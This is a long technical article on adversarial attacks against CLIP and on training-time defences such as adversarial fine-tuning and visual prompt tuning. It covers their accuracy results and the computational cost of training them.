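# Training-time adversarial defences for vision-language models and what they cost

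## How CLIP classifies images, how it is attacked, and when a defence can act

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that relates images to text. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), is one of the best known. It can sort images into categories it wasn't trained to recognise, given only the categories' names. But like other neural networks, its accuracy falls sharply on images that someone has altered by amounts too small to see.

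Training-time adversarial defences are meant to remove this weakness before the model is used. They add a round of training on altered pictures, which adjusts either the model's weights or a small learned addition to its input, called a prompt, until the model labels those pictures correctly. This training requires pictures, correct labels and computation, and a method that needs little of one can need a lot of another.

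### Classification by similarity to text

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder $f$ turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the text encoder $g$ turns a piece of text $t$ into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained the pair on 400 million pictures with accompanying text, rewarding the encoders when a picture's embedding lay close to that of its own text and far from those of the other texts in the batch. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

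$$s(x,t)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t)\|}$$

To classify images with CLIP, a user puts each class name into a template such as "a photo of a [class]", runs the sentences through the text encoder once and keeps the embeddings. The image encoder then embeds each new image, and CLIP picks the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no training examples for the task, so a user can switch tasks by changing the list of class names.

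A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities. For class $k$,

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ is a number that CLIP learned in pre-training. OpenAI capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100. Suppose the candidates are three breeds of cat, and a picture of a Siamese has a cosine similarity of 0.28 to "Siamese", 0.25 to "Birman" and 0.22 to "Ragdoll" (invented figures). Multiplied by 100 these become 28, 25 and 22, and the softmax gives 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%. So CLIP can look very sure of itself on the strength of a gap of 0.03 between two cosines.

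Papers on defence often leave $\tau$ out of the printed formula. That formula would give probabilities of 34.3%, 33.3% and 32.3% in the example. The predicted class would be the same, because dividing by $\tau$ does not change the order of the classes, but the loss that an attacker tries to maximise would be much flatter.

### Adversarial images and the perturbation budget

An adversarial image is an image altered within a small limit so that the model misclassifies it. *Robust CLIP* (2024) puts this formally for CLIP as a zero-shot classifier. Given a picture $x$ with correct label $y$, an adversarial image $z$ satisfies

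$$\arg\max_k\, s(z,t_k)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|z-x\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. Most work on CLIP uses the maximum norm ($p=\infty$), so $\varepsilon$ is the most that any single pixel value can change, with no limit on how many values change. The usual budget is 1/255 of the full range, and 4/255 is a harsher setting.

The 255 is there because an ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 1/255 therefore lets an attacker change every value by one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such images discard any detail finer than one step, so a classifier should not respond to differences smaller than that.

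Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why networks respond to such small changes. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, an attacker who shifts every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by $\varepsilon mn$. CLIP commonly takes images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which have 150,528 values. Shifting each value by 1/255, or one intensity level, therefore moves the output by about $590m$. CLIP's encoders are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks in general behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. As evidence, they used this reasoning to build an attack, the fast gradient sign method, which fooled a range of networks in one step.

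### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack repeats that step several times. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, projected gradient descent (PGD) updates the picture by

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters and $L$ the loss, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The attacker starts at a random point within the budget and computes the loss. They then use backpropagation, which in training is used to update the weights, to compute how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel value. Each value moves up or down by a fixed step $\alpha$, in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ returns any value outside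 the budget to the nearest permitted one. Raising the loss in this way is gradient descent on its negative, hence the "descent" in the attack's name. PGD-10 repeats the gradient computation, step and projection ten times.

If a pixel value is 120 and the budget is 4/255, the attack can change it to anything from 116 to 124. Suppose the random start puts it at 123. If the gradient points upwards, a step of 2 takes it to 125, and the projection brings it back to 124. If the gradient has changed direction by the next round, the value drops to 122. The attack changes the other 150,527 values at the same time.

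The attack could make CLIP classify the Siamese above as a Birman just by lowering the cosine for Siamese from 0.28 to 0.26 and raising the cosine for Birman from 0.25 to 0.27. The probabilities would then be 26.8% for Siamese and 72.7% for Birman, and the loss would rise from 0.05 to 1.32.

*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, a survey by Fu and Zhang (2026), reports results for the undefended ViT-B/32 version of CLIP on OxfordPets, a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds. The model labels 87.4% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 1.0% under PGD-10 at 1/255. That is below the 2.7% expected from random guessing, because the attacker knows the right answer and steers the model away from it.

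*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) had earlier reported 87.44% and 1.04% for the same test. The survey's figures for several defended models also match that paper's, some to the second decimal, so the two probably report the same measurement rather than independent ones. The paper's results do show that OxfordPets is not unusual. Across 16 datasets, CLIP's average accuracy fell from 61.51% to 2.70% at 1/255, and to 0.09% at 4/255. Accuracy held up better on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, than on most of the others, but still fell from 85.66% to 14.67%. On photographs of aircraft models, it was only 20.10% before the attack and zero after.

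As a control, Xing and colleagues also added random noise of up to 4/255, four times the smaller attack budget, to unaltered pictures, and average accuracy stayed at 61.61%. The damage therefore comes from the direction of the change rather than its size. The attacker has to find the right direction among 150,528 dimensions, which was possible in these tests because the attack had full access to the model's weights and gradients.

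### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

If the attacker's search is the danger, a defender can run the same search first and train on what it finds. Mądry and colleagues wrote this down as a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation fixes the parameters $\theta$ and searches for the image change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then fixes the altered image and adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on it. Training alternates between the two steps on each batch. When defending CLIP, $\theta$ includes only the parameters the defender chooses to adjust, such as the image encoder's weights or a prompt of a few thousand numbers.

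In practice, researchers approximate the inner maximum with a few steps of PGD. Xing and colleagues used two steps when they fine-tuned models for comparison and ten when they attacked them. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so the inner loop accounts for much of the computation in training.

The loss has many local peaks, so PGD could easily stop at a low one and leave the defender training on weak attacks. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, without outliers. They conjectured from this that a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. Networks trained this way kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 46% on small photographs (CIFAR10) against the strongest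 attacks the researchers tried. This evidence is experimental and comes from small pictures and networks trained from scratch, and the researchers acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. A defence of CLIP that withstands PGD therefore still needs to be tested against stronger attacks.

Training on random noise instead of searching for adversarial perturbations takes almost no extra computation, but it gave little or no protection when Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST, with a much larger budget of 0.25. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial images they made with their one-step method. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%.

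### What "labelled adversarial data" means

The literature says that training-time defences need labelled adversarial data. The defender usually starts with an ordinary labelled dataset and generates adversarial images from it during training, rather than using a stored collection of hand-labelled adversarial images. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for CLIP as alternating between creating adversarial images from the current batch and using them to update the weights. The training program can discard each adversarial image after use because the update changes the weights, and the perturbation that was most harmful before may no longer be.

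An adversarial picture keeps the label of its source picture. Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training to a learner that requests labels for new points, with the human annotator replaced by a rule that "copies labels from nearby points". The rule is safe as long as the budget is small, because people can still recognise a Siamese cat after every pixel value moves by one step. The inner loop uses the copied label to push the picture away from its correct class, and the outer loop uses it to train the model to put the picture back in that class.

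ImageNet, the dataset most often used for this purpose, has over 1.2 million labelled training images. Ten passes through it would produce more than 12 million adversarial images, which take computation to make but need no new annotation because they reuse ImageNet's labels.

*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao et al., 2022), which first posed the problem of making CLIP robust on tasks it has not trained for, describes its training set of 1.2 million ImageNet pictures as small. The set is about 0.3% of the size of CLIP's 400 million pairs. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (2024), however, lists reliance on "a large-scale generic dataset like the entire ImageNet" among the drawbacks of the approach. Most defenders use ImageNet as a proxy dataset, hoping that the robustness they train on it carries over to pets, aircraft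 or satellite images. Annotation becomes a real expense only if it does not carry over, because they then have to label pictures from the actual task. Some methods make and use adversarial images without class labels.

### When a defence acts and what it changes

A training-time defence changes the model, or a prompt attached to it, before deployment and makes no changes afterwards, so most of the extra computation happens in advance. A test-time defence runs on each image as it arrives, which adds computation to every prediction.

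Defences also differ in what they change. Some alter the model's weights, usually those of the image encoder. Others keep both encoders frozen and learn a prompt. A visual prompt adds tokens or a border of pixels to the image input, while a text prompt replaces the words around the class name with learned vectors. A third group leaves the model and prompts unchanged and modifies the incoming image or its embedding.

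| What changes | Before deployment | When a picture arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder's weights | Adversarial fine-tuning | – |
| Visual prompt | Adversarial prompt tuning | Test-time prompt tuning |
| Text prompt | Adversarial prompt tuning | Test-time prompt tuning |
| Input picture | – | Purification or counter-perturbation of pixels |
| Embedding | – | Purification of the embedding |

Published surveys classify defences somewhat differently. Xu and Sun (2025), in *Navigating the Trade-off*, sort them by whether they modify the model's parameters and when they act. Their two groups are adversarial fine-tuning and test-time methods that leave the parameters unchanged. Prompt tuning at test time fits neither group well, since it acts late but learns a prompt. Fu and Zhang put it in a separate class, test-time adaptation, and reserve "training-free" for methods that change only the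 image or the embeddings. Of the ten training-time methods in their overview, eight update encoder or whole-model weights and two learn text prompts. Visual prompts do not appear among the ten, although Mao and colleagues had applied their training loss to visual prompts as well as to weights.

A defence that acts at test time may still need some preparation beforehand. *TAPT* (2024) proposes a form of test-time prompt tuning that needs no annotations and no training set for the task, but it compares the embeddings of incoming images with statistics already computed on a public dataset such as ImageNet.

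## Training a visual prompt on labelled adversarial images

A defender can train a visual prompt and leave CLIP's weights unchanged. Mao and colleagues did this in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (ICLR 2023). Later papers call the method AdvVP, for adversarial visual prompt.

### The training loop

Most of these experiments use ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a transformer. The encoder cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 square patches, turns each patch into a token, which is a list of 768 numbers, and adds a class token at the front. The tokens exchange information in each of 12 layers, and CLIP computes the picture's embedding from the last layer's class token.

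AdvVP adds learned numbers at two points. A border changes the outer pixels of the picture, and $m$ prompt tokens enter the sequence directly after the class token:

$$\{c_{\text{cls}},\;P_1,\dots,P_m,\;e_1(x),\dots,e_{49}(x)\}$$

Let $P$ stand for the border and the prompt tokens together, and $f_P(x)$ for the embedding of a picture with both in place. The class descriptions $t_1,\dots,t_K$, such as "a photo of a Siamese", stay fixed. The training program repeats four steps:

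1. Take a batch of pictures with their labels.
2. Run PGD on the pictures with the prompt in place.
3. Put the finished adversarial pictures through the prompted model and compute the loss again.
4. Change only $P$, so that this loss falls.

Steps 2 and 3 use the same loss, which Mao and colleagues named TeCoA, for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. It is the cross-entropy of CLIP's own zero-shot prediction:

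$$L(P;x,y)=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f_P(x),g(t_y))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(\cos(f_P(x),g(t_k))/\tau\big)}$$

Zhou and colleagues restate the whole procedure in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* as two optimisation problems. The attack solves

$$\tilde{x}=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(P;x',y)$$

and the training solves

$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,L(P;\tilde{x},y).$$

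This is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues with $P$ in the place of the model's weights.

The word "contrastive" refers to how the loss treats the wrong classes. The derivative of the loss with respect to the similarity $s_k$ is $p_k/\tau$ for a wrong class and $(p_k-1)/\tau$ for the correct one. In the invented example of the attacked Siamese cat, CLIP gave Siamese 26.8%, Birman 72.7% and Ragdoll 0.5%. With $1/\tau=100$, the derivatives are about −73, +73 and +0.5. An update therefore pulls the embedding towards the text for Siamese and pushes it away from the text for Birman. Ragdoll has little effect on the update because its probability was already low.

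This loss does not use unaltered pictures. Zhou and colleagues consider this a drawback because nothing in the training stops the prompt from worsening CLIP's predictions on them. They also object that the fixed class descriptions cover a picture's content but contain no information about the attack.

### Choosing the settings

Mao and colleagues' larger prompt has 200 tokens and a border 40 pixels wide. A smaller one, which Zhou and colleagues took from the published code, has 5 tokens and a border of 30 pixels. The number of values to learn follows from the geometry. Each token has 768 numbers, and the border is what remains of a 224-pixel square after removing a smaller square from its centre, in three colours:

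$$200\times768+3\,(224^2-144^2)=153{,}600+88{,}320=241{,}920$$

$$5\times768+3\,(224^2-164^2)=3{,}840+69{,}840=73{,}680$$

Zhou and colleagues report matching totals of 0.24 and 0.07 million. The border must lie inside the 224-pixel picture, covering its edge, because a border around the outside would bring the totals to 0.28 and 0.10 million.

The prompt covers a large part of the image. The 30-pixel border takes up 46% of the frame and the 40-pixel one 59%. The narrower border reaches only the outer ring of 24 patches, while the wider one reaches 40 of the 49, leaving the middle nine untouched. A wider border gives the defender more values to adjust but covers more of the picture.

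Extra tokens leave the whole image visible, but the encoder has to process them in every layer, and adding 200 of them lengthens the sequence from 50 tokens to 250. The image encoder has about 88 million weights, and even the larger prompt has less than 0.3% as many parameters. Training only the prompt reduces computation by much less than it reduces the number of trained parameters, because the gradient still has to pass back through the whole frozen encoder to reach the prompt.

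Zhou and colleagues follow Mao and colleagues in training against an attack that takes two steps of 1/255 within a budget of 1/255. At this step size, the attack needs at least two steps to cover the whole permitted range, because a pixel value that starts at one end is 2/255 away from the other. Two steps may not be enough to find a strong attack, however, and Zhou and colleagues used 100 when they tested the result.

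A larger perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ makes the task harder. In few-shot experiments, AdvVP's average accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, was 12.5% at 1/255 and 2.0% at 4/255. Methods that also learned a text prompt averaged over 9% at 4/255.

Training uses stochastic gradient descent for ten epochs (passes through the training data), with a learning rate that starts at 40 and falls along a cosine curve. This starting rate is unusually high; the same paper uses 0.0035 for its other visual and text prompts. The prompt probably needs such a high rate because each border pixel has very little influence on the loss and its gradients point in different directions for different images, so the average gradient is tiny.

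### Prompt tuning against fine-tuning

In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, Mao and colleagues studied what makes robustness carry over to tasks outside the training set. They compared visual prompt tuning with fine-tuning, each with and without their text-guided loss. They report that visual prompt tuning worked better than fine-tuning when the loss did not use text, and that fine-tuning worked better when it did.

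The probable explanation is that CLIP uses text embeddings as its zero-shot classifier, so an image embedding is only useful if it stays in the right position relative to them. A loss without text can teach the encoder to give steady embeddings on the training images while they drift away from the text. Fine-tuning can change 88 million weights, and *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that direct adversarial fine-tuning tends to overfit its dataset and lose the generality of pre-training. A prompt has far fewer parameters, so it can do less of this damage. When the loss ties every adversarial image to the text of its class, the embeddings drift less and fine-tuning's extra weights become an advantage.

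Mao and colleagues report an average gain in robust accuracy of about 31 percentage points across ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets, though the ImageNet result does not measure transfer because they trained on that dataset. They credit the gain to their approach as a whole, but it probably comes from text-guided fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues' figures for AdvVP, trained on all of ImageNet, imply a gain of only about 21 points, though on a different selection of datasets.

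An independent rerun points the same way. The supplement to *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* applies the TeCoA loss to both methods on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and tests the results on 16 datasets with PGD-10 at 1/255. Separating the training dataset from the other 15 gives these averages:

| Model | Robust, CIFAR100 | Robust, other 15 | Clean, CIFAR100 | Clean, other 15 |
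|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 19.5% | 17.6% | 63.5% | 59.8% |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 39.3% | 20.2% | 69.5% | 55.1% |
| Visual prompt | 37.9% | 14.3% | 57.0% | 33.9% |

On its training dataset, the prompt was almost as robust as the fine-tuned encoder. On other datasets, it made CLIP less robust than it was with no defence and lowered clean accuracy by 26 points. On photographs of food, clean accuracy fell from 76.8% to 24.8% with the prompt, but only to 69.6% with fine-tuning.

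This does not fit well with the idea that a prompt is safe because it is small. According to the supplement, the prompt's results are weaker because it has fewer parameters to update, but that would more naturally explain a prompt that changes too little. Here the prompt changed a great deal, in a way that suited CIFAR100 and few other datasets.

Xing and colleagues measured an average of only 2.70% for undefended CLIP on their own 16 datasets, with the same attack and budget. The attack in the supplement was probably weaker, so the supplement's results are more useful for comparing the three models than for judging how robust any of them is.

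### Class-wise prompts for ordinary classifiers

A few months before Mao and colleagues posted their paper, a simpler experiment had already exposed the weakness of a single prompt. Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*, worked with ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier without a text encoder, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They kept the network frozen and learned a pattern $\delta$, eight pixels wide, to add to every picture:

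$$\min_{\delta}\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x+\delta,y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(x'+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The first term keeps the classifier accurate on unaltered images, and the second keeps it accurate on attacked ones. The weight $\lambda$, which was set to 1, balances the two. The perturbation budget was 8/255, eight times the usual 1/255 for CLIP.

| Prompt on the frozen ResNet18 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-10 |
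|---|---|---|
| None | 94.92% | 0% |
| One, trained on clean pictures | 94.48% | 0% |
| One, trained on adversarial pictures | 27.75% | 16.9% |
| One per class, trained separately | 19.69% | 13.91% |
| One per class, trained jointly | 57.57% | 34.75% |

Adversarially training one visual prompt lowered clean accuracy by 67 points and raised robustness by 17 points, on a task where random guessing is 10% accurate. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the prompt's limited capacity. An attacker can design a separate perturbation for each image, while the defender must use the same pattern against all of them.

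Their first remedy was to learn a separate prompt for each class, using only images of that class. Because the class of a new image is unknown, the program tries every prompt, records the network's score for that prompt's own class, and picks the class with the highest score. This did even worse than the single prompt.

A "cat" prompt trained only on cat images can lower its loss by making the network classify any image as a cat. Chen and colleagues compare this to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that makes a network give a chosen answer whatever else the image contains. Each of the ten prompts, when added to a picture of a ship, makes the network confidently predict that prompt's own class.

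Joint training repaired much of this by adding three penalties that connect the prompts. For the picture of a ship, they require by a small margin that:

- "ship" under the ship prompt scores higher than "cat" under the cat prompt, which is the comparison the selection rule makes;
- "ship" scores higher than "cat" even under the cat prompt, so that the cat prompt cannot act as a trigger;
- "ship" scores higher under the ship prompt than under any other.

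The penalty against triggers mattered most. By itself it raised accuracy under attack from 13.91% to 25.40%, whereas the penalty for correct selection alone lowered it slightly, to 13.01%. Using both penalties raised accuracy to 32.39%, and using all three raised it to 34.75%.

These figures did not hold against a better-informed attacker. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-Aware Prompting*, retested the method on the same dataset and type of network. With Chen and colleagues' own selection rule, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.26%, close to the original result. When the attacker knew the prompts and attacked the prompted picture, accuracy fell to 0.01%, even though Xu and colleagues had retrained the defence against this kind of attack.

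The original test may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues describe their test images as adversarial examples against the underlying network, with the prompt added afterwards. The test therefore partly measures whether the prompt disrupts an attack designed for a different input. AdvVP avoids this problem because its training attacks are computed with the prompt in place, and Zhou and colleagues also attack the prompted model in testing.

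The class-wise design also scales badly. A task with 1,000 classes needs 1,000 prompts and, under the original selection rule, 1,000 predictions for each image. It also suits CLIP poorly, because users can change the list of classes at any time and the new classes would have no prompts.

### What a fixed prompt can correct

Part of the weakness follows from the way a transformer uses its tokens. In each layer, a token collects information from the others by attention: it gives every token a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and takes the weighted average of their contents. Without a prompt, suppose that one attention unit in the first layer computes the average $o_i$ for patch $i$. Prompt tokens compete for the same attention. If they receive a share $a_i$ of it, the result becomes

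$$o_i'=(1-a_i)\,o_i+a_i\,u_i$$

where $u_i$ is an average of the prompt tokens' contents. Those contents are the same for every picture. The prompt can therefore dilute what a patch learns from the other patches and add something from a fixed stock, but the relative weights among the patches stay as they were. If an attack has made a patch attend twice as much to a misleading corner as to the animal's face, the ratio is still two to one with the prompt in place.

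The border is similarly constrained. The encoder turns pixels into tokens with a fixed linear map, so adding the same border to two pictures shifts the corresponding patch tokens by the same amount in both. The attacker's perturbation differs from picture to picture, so the border cannot subtract it.

From the second layer onwards, the tokens already carry the prompt's influence, and the attention weights change with them. The prompt can then steer the encoder towards processing that small changes disturb less, and AdvVP's gain on CLIP shows that this helps somewhat. But the prompt has to do this using weights that OpenAI trained for another purpose, whereas fine-tuning can change how the encoder calculates the attention weights.

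The prompt is limited by how it is added to the image as well as by being the same for every image. Xu and colleagues also learned a single prompt for all classes, but added it to the image's Fourier spectrum, which describes the image as a sum of waves. Their prompt changes the waves' positions (the phase) or strengths (the amplitude). Shifting a wave changes the pixels by an amount that depends on how strong that wave is in the image, so the same prompt produces a different correction for each image. On CIFAR-10, the model with this prompt had 87.54% accuracy on clean images and 31.81% under AutoAttack. The attacker in that comparison did not know the prompt, so 31.81% is probably too high.

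### How failure shows in training

In a successful run, the loss on adversarial images keeps falling. Zhou and colleagues show a failed run, trained with the TeCoA loss on eight images per class of a texture dataset, in which the loss stopped falling soon after the start. Another run with the same set-up trained normally. A model that gives all $K$ classes equal probability has a loss of $\ln K$, or 3.85 for the 47 textures in this dataset. If the loss flattens near that value, the prompt has learned nothing about the classes.

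They think CLIP did not recognise the clean pictures in the small sample well enough to learn from attacked versions of them. To check, they first tuned the prompt on the clean pictures and then trained it adversarially on the same data, and both clean and robust accuracy recovered. Adding a loss term for clean pictures had the same effect in a single stage.

AdvVP failed more completely in some of the few-shot experiments. With 16 training pictures for each of 101 dishes, it classified 1.07% of unaltered food photographs correctly, compared with 80.5% for undefended CLIP and 0.99% for guessing. On a dataset of human actions, also with 101 classes, it scored 0.97%.

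An average can hide such a collapse. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* reports a mean clean accuracy of 56.4% for AdvVP on OxfordPets over three runs, with a standard deviation of 38.2. Runs of 83.4%, 83.4% and 2.4%, none of them close to the mean, would produce those two numbers. Guessing among the 37 breeds would achieve about 2.4%.

Robust accuracy can even rise when a model collapses. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, undefended CLIP scored 0.03% under attack, and AdvVP with eight images per class scored 9.77%. But AdvVP's clean accuracy was only 9.87%. A model that gives the same answer for every image is right about a tenth of the time, and no attack can change its answer. A defender who tracks only robust accuracy would record a gain of almost ten points, so clean accuracy needs to be tracked alongside it throughout training.

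A shortage of training images may not explain all these failures. Zhou and colleagues kept AdvVP's learning rate of 40 for every dataset, including some with a few hundred training images, while the prompts that did better used 0.0035. A rate that suits ImageNet may well be too high for a small dataset, but the comparison changes too many things at once to isolate the effect of the learning rate.

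### Visual prompts in 2025 and 2026

Few researchers now propose a fixed visual prompt as the main defence for CLIP. It is mostly used as a baseline, or as a second setting in papers about fine-tuning. In the second case, researchers train perhaps 100 tokens with the loss they designed for the encoder's weights, to test whether that loss also helps with prompts. AdvVP's recipe has changed little in these papers, and the learning rate is still 40.

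Xu and colleagues followed Chen and colleagues in adding prompts to ordinary classifiers. They trained their prompts on ResNet18 and moved them unchanged to a larger network, whose accuracy under AutoAttack rose from zero to 41.81%. The defence is again weaker when the attacker knows the prompts. On ResNet18, such an attacker brought accuracy down to 27.95% with 20 steps and 17.64% with 40, which suggests that more steps would lower it further. The prompts hold up better when added to a network that has already had adversarial training. Accuracy against the informed attacker was then 47.94% after 20 steps and 47.04% after 40, though most of that robustness comes from the network's trained weights.

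## Calculating the cost of a training run

Training a visual prompt takes almost as much computation as training CLIP's whole image encoder, even though the prompt is small. Most of the computation goes into making the adversarial images, which takes the same amount whichever parameters the defender trains.

### Counting passes through the network

Take one forward pass of the image encoder on one picture as the unit of cost. Nearly all of the work in it is matrix multiplication. A layer with weights $W$ turns its input $X$ into $Y=XW$, and backpropagation through that layer can involve two more multiplications of the same size:

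$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial X}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}\,W^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=X^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}$$

The backward pass involves two matrix multiplications for each weight matrix. The first carries the gradient back to the previous layer, and eventually to the pixels or the prompt. The second gives the gradient used to update the weights, and a program can skip it when the weights are frozen. If 1 unit is the compute used by a forward pass, a backward pass takes about 1 unit when the weights are frozen and about 2 units when they are being trained.

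Each attack step needs a forward pass and a backward pass to the pixels, or 2 units. After $k$ steps, the update takes another 2 units for a prompt and 3 for the encoder's weights. With $N$ images, $E$ epochs and a cost of $c$ per forward pass, the totals are

$$C_{\text{prompt}}=N E\,(2k+2)\,c,\qquad C_{\text{fine-tune}}=N E\,(2k+3)\,c.$$

With a two-step attack, prompt tuning takes 6 units of computation per image and fine-tuning takes 7, so freezing the weights saves 14%. With a ten-step attack, they take 22 and 23 units, and the saving is 4%. In ordinary training, with no attack, freezing the weights would save a third.

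This count assumes that the program skips the weight gradients during the attack. If it instead computes them at every step and discards them, fine-tuning rises from 7 units to 9 at $k=2$.

Freezing the weights does save memory. Gradient descent with momentum stores a gradient and a running average for every trained number. At four bytes per value, these take about 700 MB for the encoder's 88 million weights and 2 MB for AdvVP's larger prompt. Freezing the weights also saves storage if each task has its own defence. A hundred fine-tuned encoders would take up about 35 GB, and a hundred prompts about 100 MB plus one shared encoder. The storage saving disappears if a single fine-tuned encoder serves every task, which is the aim of zero-shot robustness.

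### The effect of prompt length

The unit cost $c$ depends on how many tokens the encoder processes. AdvVP's longer prompt raises that number from 50 to 250. For $n$ tokens of width $d=768$, one layer performs about

$$12nd^2+2n^2d$$

multiplications. The first term covers the layer's weights, and the second covers attention, which compares every token with every other. Attention adds only 1% to the first term at 50 tokens and 5% at 250, so the cost grows roughly in line with the number of tokens. A forward pass with the long prompt costs about 5.1 units.

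At $k=2$, training that prompt therefore takes about 31 units of compute per image, more than four times as much as fine-tuning the whole encoder. It probably also needs more memory, because backpropagation needs stored intermediate results for every token. With 256 images in a batch, storing a single copy of the 200 extra tokens at each of the 12 layers would take 1.9 GB, which alone is more than the momentum optimiser saves.

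The smaller, 5-token prompt adds only about 10% to each pass. The border adds no tokens, so its width barely affects the cost.

The long prompt also makes every later prediction take about five times as much compute, whereas a fine-tuned encoder runs at the same speed as the original. A defender could use that extra compute to run a better model instead. ViT-B/16, a version of CLIP that cuts the picture into smaller patches, processes 197 tokens, fewer than ViT-B/32 with the long prompt. Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned both versions with the TeCoA loss at 1/255 in *AGFT*. ViT-B/16 averaged 60.1% accuracy on clean images and 42.1% under PGD, against 56.9% and 38.5% for ViT-B/32. However, the larger version may help only when its weights can change. In *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, prompts trained on a few images per class were no more robust on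 ViT-B/16 than on ViT-B/32.

### The 49.9-day run

According to *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, training AdvVP on all of ImageNet took 49.9 days on one NVIDIA A40 GPU. The paper compares AdvVP with its own method, FAP, which learns text and visual prompts from a few images per class. The accuracies in this comparison are averages over other datasets, measured under a 100-step attack with a perturbation budget of 1/255.

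| Method | ImageNet images used | Trained parameters | Time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvVP | 16 per class (1.25%) | 0.07 million | 0.65 days | 41.96% | 12.97% |
| AdvVP | All | 0.24 million | 49.9 days | 46.58% | 25.21% |
| FAP | 16 per class (1.25%) | 0.42 million | 0.71 days | 48.18% | 25.06% |
| FAP | 32 per class (2.49%) | 0.43 million | 1.43 days | 49.93% | 25.39% |

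FAP matched the robustness of the full AdvVP run in about a seventieth of the time. The small differences in accuracy mean little, because the paper's more detailed results for 16 images per class imply clean averages one or two points away from the figures above. Those averages are about 43.6% for AdvVP and 47.3% for FAP on the same ten datasets.

At AdvVP's usual ten epochs, 49.9 days works out to 3.0 images per second. The paper also specifies five epochs for training on ImageNet and evaluating on other datasets, which would give 1.5 images per second.

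Both rates are very slow for this model. The formula gives about 270 billion arithmetic operations for an image with the long prompt at $k=2$. NVIDIA rates the A40 at 37.4 trillion operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic, which is enough for almost 140 such images a second. Real programs fall well short of the rated speed, but this one would have reached only about 2% of it.

The other rows show a similar pace, with all four runs processing between 2.6 and 3.0 images per second if each lasted ten epochs. Doubling FAP's images doubled its time, as expected from the formula. But the full AdvVP run had 80 times as many images as the small one, and its longer prompt meant each pass needed about 4.6 times as much compute, so it should have taken about 370 times as long. It took only 77 times as long. The extra prompt tokens made no visible difference to the running time, which suggests that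 something other than the image encoder was limiting the speed.

The text encoder is one possible explanation for both the low speed and the missing effect of the longer prompt. In this version of CLIP, encoding a class description takes about two-thirds as much computation as encoding an image, so encoding all 1,000 ImageNet descriptions is equivalent to 680 image passes. AdvVP's descriptions never change, so a program can encode them once and reuse the results. If it instead encodes them again at every forward pass, the added computation per image depends on the batch size: 2.6 units for a batch of 256 images, but about 170 for a batch of 4. The length of the visual prompt would then have little effect on speed. Slow reading of images from disk could produce a similar pattern.

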